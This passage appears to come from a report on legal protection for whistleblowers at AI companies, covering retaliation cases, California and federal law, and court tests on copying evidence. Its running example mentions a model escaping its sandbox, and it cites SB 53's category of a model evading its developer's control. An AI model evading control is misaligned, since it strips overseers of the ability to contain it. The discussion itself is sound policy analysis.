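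But the files also held personal data about Tesla's staff that was unrelated to the faulty brakes. Tesla later notified about 75,000 people, mostly current and former employees, that the leak had exposed their information. The company sued two former employees it held responsible, had their devices seized, and obtained court orders forbidding them to use or share the data. Krupski told the BBC that the experience had been terrifying and that he sometimes barely slept. In variant C of the running example, the evaluator who downloads a whole folder could also expose other people's personal data, though on a smaller scale, because she does not know whose information is in it.

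Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, in 2021 for breaking its code of conduct and security policies. Her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Axios reported that Mitchell used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google's security systems locked Mitchell's account the month before her dismissal, and the company said the account had moved thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts.

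Mitchell's case illustrates the practical risk of copying internal records. Google noticed the copying quickly, and then had a reason to dismiss her that did not depend on anything she had said about ethics. An employee already in conflict with management who starts a large download may give the company a similar reason. The case provides little evidence of how a company would treat someone who found a dangerous model, because Mitchell was reportedly looking for signs of discrimination.

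### Speaking out without records

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI's exit terms would have barred him from criticising it, and he understood that he would lose his equity within 60 days if he refused them. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo has written that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He refused the terms, and kept the equity when OpenAI backed down.

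Kokotajlo disclosed no evaluation results or incident reports, but Vox published exit papers and emails that showed how the company had pressed departing staff to sign. These documents made the story hard to deny. Departing employees receive exit papers as parties to the agreement, so keeping a copy is very different from downloading someone else's file.

He was also one of the thirteen people behind the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

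- not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding equity that someone has already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

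The last request was the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that this would let safety staff disclose whatever they thought fit, which he called "obviously crazy". He argued that leaked information from a frontier lab could itself be dangerous. He also thought the letter threatened an informal bargain under which companies let their staff talk freely about AI risk as long as they kept confidential information private.

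Achiam was right that the letter left a good deal to each employee's judgement, since it doesn't specify who decides when a channel is inadequate or has failed. But his bargain also has a gap, because an employee can say in general terms that AI might be catastrophic, which many people already believe and many others dispute, but can't reveal the particular test result that might change someone's mind. Jacob Coxon's warning shows how far someone can go within those limits. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build more powerful AI. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Menin had invited him to testify to the city council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the companies.

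Coxon's warning got attention and, as far as is publicly known, did not expose any internal record. That keeps the legal risk low, but it also lets the companies reply simply that they disagree about the future. If Coxon had disclosed a suppressed incident report, they would have had to reply more specifically.

### What speaking up cost

Engineers who lose their jobs at AI companies may also lose equity, which can be worth more than their salary. Whether they keep it can depend on when they leave. Thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first shares were due to vest, when they were worth close to $1 million. The company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. Kokotajlo had a stronger claim because his shares had already vested when he resigned, and the press supported him. Someone whose case drew no press coverage might have had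 a different outcome.

None of these people appears to have published their full legal costs. Employment lawyers in the United States sometimes work for a share of any award, which helps someone like Kim or Gruendel who is suing for damages. It helps much less for someone whose company sues them, because there may be no award to share. A non-profit law firm supported Haugen, who has said that cryptocurrency investments left her financially comfortable. Krupski had neither a Silicon Valley salary nor comparable savings, and he faced court orders over his devices.

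None of the public accounts centers on a lost visa. That could equally mean that the danger is smaller than people fear or that foreign staff keep quiet. Damage to references is also hard to trace, since companies rarely explain why they decided not to hire someone. Thezvi describes the worry that companies will stop hiring safety researchers if they expect them to leak. That would harm people who had never disclosed anything.

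Several of the better-known people have nonetheless done well. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, named Kim its president a week before he sued. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, and Haugen wrote a memoir and founded a non-profit. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he did not regret joining the company but wished he had left sooner.

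These careers offer little reassurance to an ordinary engineer. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had scarce skills and reputations that grew with the publicity, and a network of AI safety organisations is able to hire people like them. A junior engineer who signs a settlement and never speaks about it gets none of these advantages. A proposal before the New York City Council would pay whistleblowers part of the fines recovered from AI companies, which could replace some lost income, but only for people whose report led to a fine.

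### How common retaliation is

There is no good estimate of how often AI companies retaliate. Studies of other industries give high figures, but they measure different things. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the identified employees who exposed a fraud, 82 per cent lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. That percentage comes from a small number of people, all involved in major scandals.

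Surveys of ordinary workers include smaller disputes. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in ten countries in 2020. In the United States, 79 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had then suffered retaliation. The organisation's figure was 44 per cent in 2017, and a 2013 survey under its earlier name found 21 per cent. Retaliation may well have increased, but it is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years. The answers probably depend heavily on how the question was asked. They also reflect what workers believed had happened, which a court might not accept.

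Only scattered numbers are available for AI companies. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about such risks. His count is an estimate by a critic, and people leave fast-growing technology companies for many reasons. Still, if he was right, most of the people who were unhappy with OpenAI's approach left without a public dispute.

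The known cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. People become known because they sued, gave interviews or had documents that a newspaper wanted. An engineer whose manager listened and fixed the problem has no reason to call a journalist, so the public cases probably make companies look worse than they are on average. But people who stayed silent out of fear or in return for money are missing too. Including them would make companies look worse, and nobody knows whether they outnumber the engineers whose managers fixed the problem.

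The reason for a dismissal is usually disputed, and safety staff find it particularly hard to prove retaliation. The usual evidence is timing, such as a dismissal days after a complaint. But someone like Gruendel, whose job is to find dangers, raises concerns all the time, so almost any dismissal will come soon after one. Written reviews from before the complaint, or records of how the company treated colleagues who broke the same rule, would be more useful than the dates, but the employer usually holds both.

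## Which disclosures United States law protects

No single federal law protects whistleblowers throughout the private sector. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but none for AI. State laws cover some of the remaining cases. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* ranks section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important protection for their employees.

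Under any of these laws, an employee's case depends on whether the law covers them, what they reported, who received the report and what they can prove about the employer's reasons for acting against them. An employee who fails on any one of these points usually loses.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Who can receive it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies; managers; colleagues who can investigate | The report contributed to the retaliation |
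| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General; federal authorities; managers; some colleagues | The report contributed to the retaliation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and some contractors | Suspected fraud, or a breach of securities rules | Federal agencies; Congress; managers | The report contributed to the retaliation |
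| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | Anyone who has reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC | The employer retaliated because of the report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, federal) | Employees and independent contractors | An AI-related breach of federal law, a badly handled danger or a security gap | Government agencies; Congress; managers | The report contributed to the retaliation |

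### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry but not independent contractors. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. She can still be protected if she turns out to be wrong. She can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also covers testimony to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry.

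The California section, which FindLaw publishes in full, protects a report even if making it is part of the employee's job. An employer therefore can't argue that a safety evaluator's warning is unprotected because giving warnings is one of her duties. The section also forbids retaliation by an employer that believes someone "may disclose" information, so a company can break the law by firing an engineer because it fears she is about to call a regulator, even if she has not yet done so.

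A big limitation of section 1102.5 is that it covers only suspected breaches of law. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides very effective help with making biological weapons if a user makes a little effort to get round its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any law, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who warns the government.

An employer that dismisses someone who made a report will nearly always give an unrelated reason. Courts often used to make the employee show that this reason was a pretext. California's Supreme Court rejected that approach for section 1102.5 claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, had reported that his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong tint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance.

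The court held that the test in section 1102.6 applies. An employee must first show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The law firm Morgan Lewis told employers in *California Supreme Court Clarifies Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2022) that the ruling had removed the employee's burden of showing pretext.

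The California test matters when an employer had mixed motives. Figure AI says it dismissed Robert Gruendel for poor performance, and he says it was because of his safety warnings. Both could be partly true. An employee in his position can win under the test if the warnings contributed to the decision and the company cannot prove that it would have fired him without them. The test helps less when the employee has also broken a genuine rule, for example by copying files.

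An exception for trade secrets could remove much of this protection. Section 1102.5 does not apply to a company's rules on keeping trade secrets confidential, or to action against an employee who breaks that confidentiality. AI companies can plausibly claim that many of their internal records contain trade secrets. If the exception is read broadly, a company could fire someone for sending such a record to a regulator, even if the record showed a crime. On a narrower reading, an employee could still safely report the crime without revealing the secret. Anyone relying on the section has good reason to leave trade secrets out of a report where possible.

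Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, according to LawAI. The immunity blocks trade secret lawsuits and prosecutions, but it doesn't give people who are fired a right to get their jobs back.

### What SB 53 adds

Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. This protection applies only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

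Nobody knows exactly how many people that includes. LawAI points out that the law's whistleblower section counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical incident if it causes a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore include anyone who works on information security, because they are responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, and expects that a court may have to decide.

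The law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators on either reading, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models. An earlier draft of the bill would have included contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

A covered employee must also be able to point to a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things:

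- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes many serious dangers. According to LawAI, it does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large the attack. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who learns that a model makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. Such a model could harm many people, but the harm would occur through separate events and in none of the ways the definition lists.

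The numerical threshold is also hard to apply. An engineer who has just watched a model get out of its sandbox can't easily say whether the foreseeable damage is $100 million or $2 billion. She only needs reasonable cause for her belief, so her estimate doesn't have to be correct. But she has to decide whether to risk her job before any court has said what counts as a reasonable estimate.

The duties SB 53 places on companies may be the more useful part of the law, because breaking any of them is a violation of law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that every California employee can report such a violation under section 1102.5, whether or not they work on safety. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large one must follow its published safety framework. Employees can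 also report a company's failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which publicly misrepresented its test results, would now probably be breaking a specific law. An employee could report that without estimating how many people might die. The company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law.

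These duties apply only if the employer has crossed the computing threshold. Outsiders often can't check this, but staff who train the models are better placed to know. In January 2026, LawAI was aware of only two companies publicly known to have crossed it, OpenAI and xAI. That same month, Kodama and Chen treated Google and Anthropic as regulated too.

#### Where a report can go

SB 53's list of recipients includes a "federal authority", but the law does not define the term, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. The list omits the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

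The recipients' power to act is less clear. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A warning could therefore reach the right office without changing anything. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should provide the first official evidence of how much people use the law.

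SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from entering into an agreement that stops a covered employee from making these reports to the permitted recipients. Newspapers are not among those recipients, so Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion piece by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the ban when it describes it as covering agreements that would bar employees from speaking publicly.

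Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53's own protection has no exception for trade secrets. A covered employee who gives the Attorney General a technical record of a catastrophic danger is therefore in a better position than one relying on the older law. But if the danger is legal, the company might still sue her over the secret, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. She could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

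#### What an employee can win

The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. An employee can also ask a California court for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An early order could matter more than money several years later to someone on a work visa, who may have about 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job.

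Lawyers disagree about whether SB 53 itself provides compensation. The two lawyers in Bloomberg Government complain that it does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover economic losses or damages for emotional distress. Greenberg Traurig's guide for employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, says that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm suffered. SB 53 mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages. But it preserves every remedy available under other state laws, so an employee who reported a violation could seek damages under section 1102.5. Someone who reported only a danger that broke no law would have a harder time arguing for damages. They might have to add a claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, a judge-made rule whose results are hard to predict.

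The fines are unlikely to deter retaliation. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each breach of its reporting and safety duties, but the civil penalty for retaliating against the employee who exposed the breach is at most $10,000.

### Securities law and stock market listings

Securities law mostly protects people who report fraud, so it can help an AI engineer if the company has misled investors about the danger she found. In her complaints to the SEC, Frances Haugen accused Facebook of misleading investors in this way.

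Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud, or a breach of SEC rules, to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager. A dangerous test result alone does not bring a report under section 806, but it may be evidence of securities fraud if the company has told its shareholders that no model showed a dangerous capability.

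In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower needs to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, not that the employer wanted to punish her. Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank UBS, said that it fired him after he complained of pressure to skew his research. Under this standard, a manager who fires a safety researcher because her reports might delay a share sale can break the law even if he bears her no ill will.

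The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and gives employees much longer to sue, but only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, an executive at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations only to senior management before the company dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. An employee who follows company policy by telling her manager first therefore has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company fires her before she contacts the SEC.

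Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report internally, but it generally covers only listed companies. Dodd-Frank also covers private companies, since they can defraud the investors who buy their shares, but it protects only employees who report to the SEC. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, so their AI staff can use both laws. OpenAI and Anthropic grew very large as private companies. An employee of a private company who tells only a manager generally has neither law to rely on. A later listing is unlikely to help someone the company has already fired. xAI was private when it dismissed Devin Kim in September 2025, nine months before SpaceX's planned listing.

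Sarbanes-Oxley's protection is less certain for employees of private companies connected with listed ones. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recount complaints by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's private contractors. An engineer at a private AI company that supplies a listed one might try to rely on that ruling, but lower courts have often required a closer connection to fraud on the listed company's shareholders.

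### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not appear to contain an anti-retaliation section like SB 53's, but it gives employees more violations to report. Kodama and Chen note that it will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and to publish more detailed safety frameworks.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already protects engineers more than the new Act does. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person. Illinois applies a similar danger standard to all employees. An engineer in New York or Chicago who warns of a lawful danger may therefore be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco.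 New York's law, however, protects only reports made to a supervisor or a public body.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including those at companies that are not frontier developers. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI or a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology. They could also report a substantial and specific danger to national security or public health or safety if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths, and Gantt thinks the example of users' psychotic episodes would qualify.

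The bill would let people report to government agencies, Congress or their managers. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days. An employee who won would be reinstated and receive double back pay. Employers could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration.

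Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Another proposal, a draft in the House of Representatives, would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft, known as the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. But if it suspended SB 53's duties, California employees would have fewer violations to report.

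Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass Grassley's bill, but they find several gaps in it. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under the bill, a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company failed to respond to it appropriately. The federal law for government employees protects reports of a substantial danger without that second requirement. An employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, as proof that it had acted appropriately. This seems a serious weakness, since companies rarely do nothing.

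The bill also leaves out people who work for outside evaluators. Suppose a researcher at METR discovers that an AI company has misreported the results of a joint test. Because she works for METR, the bill would not protect her from retaliation by the AI company. The company can't fire her, but it could end METR's access or press METR to take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and applying the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence that person's work under a contract. Reinstatement and back pay would do little for an evaluator who kept her job but lost access to a model, so courts would probably need the power to order other remedies.

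They also want the bill to cover reports of state AI law violations and to protect whistleblowers' unvested shares and immigration status. Without protection for unvested shares, double back pay might replace only part of what engineers lose if they receive much of their pay in shares. Another proposal would presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of their report. This would make retaliation easier to prove, but safety staff report dangers so often that the presumption might apply almost every time one is dismissed. Employers could rebut the presumption, so they could still fire safety staff.

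### Telling a safety organisation or a journalist

None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who takes internal records to an independent safety group. Charlie Bullock reached the same conclusion about the OpenAI dismissals and, as Nolan reported, added that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected. On that view, the three researchers would lack whistleblower protection for anything they told Ryan Greenblatt, even if it exposed a serious danger. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research inspect some of its records, but neither organisation is a government agency or an OpenAI manager.

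The case for limiting who can receive protected disclosures is fairly strong. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it, and publication can't be undone. Government offices can have secure systems and legal duties to protect what they receive, which private groups may lack.

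The leading case on disclosures to the press is *Tides v. Boeing*, which a federal appeals court covering California decided in 2011. Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that a newspaper story could alert Congress and regulators, who are permitted recipients under Sarbanes-Oxley. The court rejected this argument because Congress had listed the recipients and had not included the media. The decision does not interpret section 1102.5 or SB 53, but those laws also list their recipients, so an employee who went to the press would probably face the same objection.

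Federal labour law offers a partial exception by protecting many workers who act together over their pay or working conditions, sometimes including when they talk to journalists. An unsafe robot on the factory floor could count as a working condition, but a model that might help a stranger build a weapon probably wouldn't. Judges may also find that a dismissal violates public policy without relying on any whistleblower statute, but an engineer can't count on that.

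The best argument against Bullock's view is that the permitted recipients may be unable or unwilling to act. Agencies may lack the power to stop a danger that is legal, and a manager may be hiding it. Independent safety researchers may understand the evidence better than anyone in government, and public attention may be the only pressure that works before a release. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose protecting public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

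Federal law protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that the government was cancelling overnight missions during a hijacking alert to save on hotel costs. He told a reporter after his internal complaints failed. The government reversed the decision after the story appeared, and later fired him. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure, so he had not lost his protection.

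MacLean's case is a good argument against a rule that never protects disclosures to the press, because he revealed a dangerous decision that the public could understand without seeing any technical secrets. AI records are often different, because evidence that a model escaped may also show how to make another one escape. That is a reason to limit what someone can safely publish, but not to leave every disclosure to outsiders unprotected. A law could protect an engineer who reveals that a company hid a failed test, but not someone who publishes how to reproduce the failure.

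A right to go public only if other channels fail would still leave employees guessing whether those channels had failed, a worry Joshua Achiam raised about the "Right to Warn" letter. Courts already decide whether an employee's belief was reasonable, and could do the same here. Mistakes would do more harm than they do in reports to a regulator, though, because a disclosure can't be taken back once it is published. Protecting confidential disclosure to a qualified evaluator would carry less risk than protecting publication, and would help in at least some cases where government lacks the expertise. No current US law clearly protects such disclosure by employees of AI companies.

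### What the evaluator could report, and to whom

The evaluator in the running example tests models before release, so she is probably a covered employee under SB 53. It is less clear whether the law lets her report the escape she found.

The model's escape fits one of the behaviours listed in SB 53, evading the developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and she would need reasonable cause to think that the company's conduct created a specific danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Evidence that the model had tried to attack critical infrastructure would help her much more than evidence that it had only downloaded a software package.

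She might do better to look for a violation. The summary that called the escape a configuration fault went to managers inside the company, so it may not count as a statement by the company. If the company repeated the claim in its public safety report or in its summary to the Office of Emergency Services, she would have much firmer grounds. She could also look for a breach of the published safety framework. If a large developer had promised there to investigate every escape before release and was going ahead with the release without investigating, she could report that under section 1102.5 even if the escape was not a critical safety incident.

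She could report to her manager or the Attorney General if she had reasonable grounds of either kind. She could also report a suspected violation to the Office of Emergency Services. A letter to Congressman Greg Casar would be riskier, because it is unclear whether a single member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" or a "government agency". California's whistleblower laws would probably not protect her for sending the same account to METR or a newspaper, however serious the escape was.

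In variants A to D she has made notes, taken files or opened a mailbox, but she has not yet given any of it to a recipient, and keeping evidence is not in itself a report. She may still have some protection. If she had already told her manager that she suspected a violation, that conversation could count as a disclosure, even though reporting problems is her job. If the company noticed the download and fired her because it feared she would go to the state, she could argue that it had retaliated against a disclosure it believed she might make, though the company would answer that it fired her for the download.

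## When copying company documents keeps or loses legal protection

An employer can sometimes lawfully fire an employee for copying documents to support a report, even if the law fully protects the report itself. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting, but most don't mention copying. Judges have therefore had to decide when gathering documents as evidence, known as self-help, counts as part of the report. The leading American cases mostly involve personnel files and discrimination claims. No court appears to have ruled on copies of AI evaluation results or logs.

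### Was it the report or the copying?

An employer that punishes an employee after learning of both a report and a download will usually cite the download as the reason. Whether that defense succeeds depends partly on which law the employee sues under.

In a typical federal discrimination case, the employee first has to show that she did something the law protects and that it led to her dismissal. If the employer then gives a lawful reason, she has to prove that the reason is a pretext, which is difficult if she did copy the files. Judge Gilman explained in *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company* (2008), a decision of the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan and two other states, that the employer can be wrong about what the employee did, as long as the manager made a reasonably informed decision and honestly believed she had broken the rules. The manager in that case testified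 that he did not know why the employee had handed over the documents or who had received them.

California's test is harder for employers to meet. If the evaluator in the running example showed that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the copying alone.

A rule in the staff handbook may not be enough to prove that a company would have fired someone for copying documents. Employers often say they will fire people for certain misconduct and then don't, as Judge Kozinski noted in *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Company* (1996). The most useful evidence is how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If several engineers had emailed work files home and received only a reminder, the company would struggle to explain why it fired the one who had also complained about safety. How long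 managers knew about the copying before they acted also matters.

All of this assumes that the law does not protect the copying itself. If the law does protect it, the employer can't use the copying as its lawful reason, even if the employer is sincere.

### The six factors in Niswander

Kathleen Niswander handled claims for Cincinnati Insurance from her home. In 2003 she joined a class action accusing the company of discriminating against women, including in pay, and she came to believe her supervisor was punishing her for it. Her lawyers later asked her to search her house and office for any documents that might be "even remotely helpful".

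She had no documents about unequal pay. She sent the lawyers emails about her own performance. She also sent claim files containing customers' personal details, hoping they would help her remember how her supervisor had treated her. The company found out when it received the documents in the lawsuit, and fired her in December 2005.

The appeals court had never decided when the law protects an employee who hands over confidential documents against company policy. It asked whether her conduct was reasonable, and listed six factors:

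1. how the employee obtained the documents;
2. who received them;
3. what they contained, including how much the information needed to stay confidential and how relevant it was to her claim;
4. why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a formal request for evidence in a lawsuit;
5. the scope of the employer's privacy policy;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

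Niswander lost, even though she had the files lawfully for her work and gave them only to her lawyers. The court gave these facts little weight because she had searched the files for evidence rather than coming across it by chance. The claim files also proved nothing by themselves, so she could have told her lawyers the same things by giving them notes of what had happened.

Gilman contrasted her with Kempcke, a Monsanto manager who found documents on his company-issued computer that he thought showed a plan to push out older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and would not simply hand them back to the company. In 1998, another federal appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead because he had come across the documents innocently and had not misused them.

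The judges in Niswander disagreed about how much a lawful alternative should count. Judge McKeague thought that an employee who can preserve the evidence without breaking the policy must do so, whatever the other factors suggest. Judge Gilman would not go that far, and gave the example of someone who reasonably believes she is suffering discrimination and takes confidential documents to a lawyer for advice. The court did not have to settle the point, because so many factors counted against Niswander that no single one decided the case.

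McKeague's rule would be easier to follow, but it could defeat almost every employee's claim, since an employee can nearly always write something down. It seems fairer to ask whether her notes would prove anything. Her note that a supervisor stopped calling her may be nearly as good as the file that prompted it, but if she writes that a log showed the model reaching the internet, her note is much weaker evidence than the log itself, especially if the company denies it.

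The same court still requires employees to complain in a reasonable way. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) describes a July ruling for the employer in a case that involved both protected and unprotected conduct. An emergency medical technician had "needlessly and gratuitously" shared nude images of co-workers at work.

### Taking a document and using it

In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court developed the Niswander approach further. Joyce Quinlan was the executive director of human resources at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, which promoted a less experienced man above her in 2003. She consulted lawyers and then, without telling them, began going through files her job gave her access to. According to Justice Hoens, she copied more than 1,800 pages to show a pattern of discrimination. Some contained colleagues' salaries and Social Security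 numbers.

Curtiss-Wright learned about the copying when she produced the pages in her lawsuit. Several weeks later the chief executive gave her, as part of her normal work, an appraisal that criticised the man who had been promoted. She copied that too, and her lawyers used it to question him under oath before he had seen it. The company then fired her for what it called theft.

The trial judge told the jury that Curtiss-Wright could lawfully fire Quinlan for taking the appraisal, but not because her lawyers had used it to pursue her claim. The jury sided with her and awarded more than $4.5 million in compensation across the whole case, plus the same amount in punitive damages. An appeals court ordered a new trial on retaliation, but the state's Supreme Court reinstated the verdict by five votes to two. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010)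 sets out the seven factors the court adopted:

1. **How she got the document.** Coming across it innocently helps the employee. Deliberately looking outside her normal duties helps the employer.
2. **What she did with it.** It helps her if she showed it only to a lawyer who was assessing her claim, and hurts her if she gave it to people who had no right to see it.
3. **What it contains.** Trade secrets, confidential legal advice and colleagues' personal information all favour the employer.
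4. **Whether she broke a clear confidentiality policy.** If there was no clear policy, the court asks whether she broke her general duty of loyalty.
5. **How relevant it is, compared with the disruption to the business.** It does not count as disruption if the document merely upsets the person it describes.
6. **Why she copied it instead of requesting it through the lawsuit.** A real likelihood that the company would have thrown it away helps her.
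7. **The wider effects of the decision.** The court considers the purpose of discrimination law and the balance between employers' and employees' rights.

The New Jersey test explicitly weighs the risk that evidence will disappear. That could help an AI engineer whose company routinely deletes old logs, though she would need some reason to think it would delete the ones she copied.

Proskauer, a law firm that had filed a brief for employers in the case, called the test "murky" and complained that the court had not applied its factors one by one. The court instead accepted the trial judge's distinction between taking the appraisal and using it. Justice Albin, who dissented, called this a "hair-splitting distinction", according to Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets*. He had a point, since Quinlan's lawyers could not have used the appraisal unless she had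 taken it.

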